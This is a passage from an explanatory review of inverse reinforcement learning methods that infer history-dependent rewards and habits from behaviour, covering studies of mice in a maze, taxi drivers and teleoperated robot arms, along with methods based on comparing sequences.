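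Ke and colleagues applied SWIRL to the behavior of ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a dark maze with 127 locations. One location provided water, but at most once every 90 seconds. The method found three goals, which the researchers called water, home and explore. Letting the reward depend on the previous location as well as the current one improved predictions of held-out sequences, and letting it depend on three or four locations improved them further.

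When a mouse was exploring, the inferred reward was 0.7 for arriving at the water port from elsewhere. Once it was there, the reward was 0.4 for staying and 1.0 for leaving. The higher reward for leaving makes sense because a mouse that has just drunk has to wait for more water. But the state doesn't include the time since the last drink, so the inferred reward may depend on the previous location only because that location substitutes for the missing information, not because the mice had any preference about the past.

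In a second dataset, mice wandered around an empty arena, and the state was their current behaviour, such as sniffing or grooming. Adding the previous behaviour to the state made held-out predictions worse. Ke and colleagues suggest that the mice's behaviour was Markovian, though they mention that the way they prepared the data made the time between steps uneven. The lower held-out score is weak evidence of a Markovian policy. The model had to learn rewards for up to 729 combinations of previous, current and next behaviour, instead of 81 pairs of current and next behaviour, so estimation error could have hidden a small effect of the previous behaviour.

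Looking further back also takes more computation, since two locations in the maze already give 16,129 combinations. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) instead uses a small recurrent network that learns which past information to keep. The network estimates the current goal from the sequence so far, and each goal has an ordinary Markovian reward function. On the same maze data, the paper's model, PRISM, had an average held-out log-likelihood of −0.65 per step, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL, so a typical move is about 8 per cent more probable under PRISM.

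This comparison may put SWIRL at an unfair disadvantage. At each step, the network's input includes the mouse's current action. If Sheng and colleagues calculated the held-out scores with the same input, the network could select whichever goal best fit the action being predicted. For example, a mouse might turn left or right at random, while the model has one goal that favours left 90 per cent of the time and another that favours right equally strongly. A network that receives the turn as input can give it a probability of 0.9 every time, but without that input no prediction could do better than 0.5.

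One test of PRISM used a simulated agent with known goals. The agent tried to reach one corner of a grid and became more likely to give up each time it hit a barrier. PRISM recovered the value of each location under the two goals slightly better than a model whose goals switched without memory. Its average errors were 2.40 for the first goal and 5.60 for the second, compared with 2.51 and 6.12 for the memoryless model. The improvement on the second goal is slightly larger than the variation between test runs, but the improvement on the first is smaller than that variation, and a model with a single fixed reward function had an even lower error on the first goal, 2.06.

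Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. It divided the recordings into four phases that the researchers could recognise: approaching or leaving an object, grasping, carrying and idling. Predictions kept improving as they added goals, up to the maximum of six, but with five or more the segments became too short to interpret. They chose four goals for ease of interpretation, so four is not an estimate of how many the operators had.

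### Imitating whole sequences

An analyst who only wants to copy behaviour does not need to infer preferences. If the rewards are known, the analyst can copy even a person's attitude to risk fairly simply. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, count how often the person takes each action for each combination of state, time step and total reward so far, and build a copy that chooses actions with the same frequencies. They prove that if these frequencies are exact, the copy finishes with each total exactly as often as the person does, even if the person also responds to other parts of the past.

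By contrast, if a copy follows Ines's average policy and ignores her running total, its results would have to shift by 37.50 euros on average to match her distribution. A copy that uses the running total matches her distribution but gives no basis for predicting what she would do if the sure amount rose to 60 euros.

Larger models can use the whole history without knowing the rewards. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *TrajGAIL*, studied how taxi drivers in Shenzhen look for passengers. The state was the taxi's location and the time of day, along with local traffic and demand, and the driver could move to one of eight neighbouring areas, stay put or stop searching. One neural network generated moves from everything the driver had done in that search. A second network learned to distinguish real moves from generated ones, and its scores served as the reward for training the first. (Ke and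 colleagues, and Lazzati and Metelli in their work on utility learning, each describe their own model as the first in IRL to allow history-dependent policies, but this one already did.)

For 50 randomly chosen drivers, the model that used only the current state did worst, and predictions improved as the researchers gave the same kind of network a longer history, up to 45 steps. The full model did best, and its routes overlapped with real ones by 77 per cent on average. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in journeys on public transport:

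| Model | Overlap with real routes | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Current state only | 64.58% | −1.05 |
| Fixed history of nine steps | 74.04% | −0.23 |
| Recurrent network | 73.90% | −0.25 |
| Full model (TrajGAIL) | 76.25% | −0.22 |

The first two models have the same type of network, so the large gap between them comes from the history. But this is evidence about what helps prediction, not about what people value. A commuter's earlier stops help reveal where the commuter is going, and a taxi driver who has just come from the south is probably driving north. The state leaves out destination and direction, and a person who knew both could choose without remembering anything.

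The second network's scores do not reveal preferences either, even though Zhang and colleagues call them rewards. If real drivers and the model reach the same history equally often, the ideal score for an action is

score = driver's probability / (driver's probability + model's probability)

The scores measure how the model's choices still differ from the drivers'. If drivers turn north 60 per cent of the time and the model does so 40 per cent of the time, the score for north is 0.6. Once the model also turns north 60 per cent of the time, the score falls to 0.5. With perfect imitation, every action scores 0.5, including those that drivers strongly prefer.

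This matters when conditions change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Few past cases show what would happen if the tax fell, so a model that imitates Danish car buyers is of little help in predicting it. Economists instead estimated the buyers' preferences and used them to simulate the market under different taxes.

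### Asking people to compare sequences

Researchers can also show people two complete sequences and ask which they prefer. A common model of the answers is

log odds of preferring A to B = β × (score of A − score of B)

If the score is a sum of Markovian rewards that do not depend on the date, the order of events cannot matter. Suppose Ines's fridge stays stocked for four evenings. She could alternate between takeaway and home cooking, starting with takeaway, or have two takeaways followed by two home-cooked dinners. Both sequences contain the same states and actions, so the model predicts that she will be indifferent. If she reliably prefers to alternate, even when both sequences are reversed, a score that accounts for repetition will describe her better.

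In *multiple instance learning*, each label applies to a whole group of items, and the algorithm must infer which items matter. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) applies this approach to learning history-dependent rewards from labels on whole sequences.

Comparisons have an advantage over recorded choices, because Ines can judge a week of dinners without being in the habit of ordering them. However, she may misjudge how much a third takeaway in a row would bother her. Comparisons between two certain results also reveal little about her attitude to risk, since every increasing utility function ranks totals in the same order. A researcher would have to ask her to compare gambles instead.

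### Preference, habit or error?

The methods differ in what they require and in how they would interpret a habit.

| Method | What the analyst must specify or know | Data | How it treats a habit or error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility learning | Rewards and a way to sample transitions | Choices in several environments | Attributes it to risk, or rejects the utility function |
| Reward machines | Transitions, relevant events, possible rewards, number of internal states | 100 to 1,000 runs in simulated tests | Treats errors as noise, but can mistake a habit for a reward |
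| Switching goals | Number of goals and usually the transitions | Long sequences | Can mistake a habit for a goal |
| Sequence imitation | What to record | Large collections of sequences | Copies it |
| Comparisons | Which sequences to show | Many judgements | Avoids habits of action, but not errors of judgement |

Choices can look random because people make mistakes or because they respond to passing circumstances that the analyst cannot see. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the Boltzmann formula from the second explanation, assuming that people never make mistakes. The derivation also assumes that these circumstances carry over from one period to the next only through the recorded state. A bad mood that lasts for days would break this assumption, and its effect on choices could look like a response to the past.

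Habits are a harder problem. Suppose repeating last night's dinner gives Ines an extra reward of b. In a one-off choice, this adds βb to the log odds of repeating it. A habit of strength κ adds κ to the same log odds, so if κ = βb, the two explanations predict the same choices, and more data of the same kind cannot separate them.

A dislike of repetition and a habit of switching can lead to different choices when Ines has to plan ahead. Suppose she has a bare fridge, did not order in last night and has two dinners left before a trip. Tonight a takeaway is worth 2 and shopping and cooking is worth 1. In one version, she knows that a friend will cook for her tomorrow. In the other, she knows that her friends will order a takeaway. If she dislikes repetition, a takeaway tonight makes tomorrow's worth 1 less in the second version, which cancels out its advantage over cooking. With β = 1, she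 should order in tonight 73 per cent of the time in the first version and 50 per cent in the second. A habit of switching depends only on what she did last night, so it would produce no difference between the versions.

A difference between the two versions would be good evidence that she has a preference about repetition. If there is no difference, she may be acting out of habit, or she may dislike repetition but not think about tomorrow when choosing tonight's dinner.
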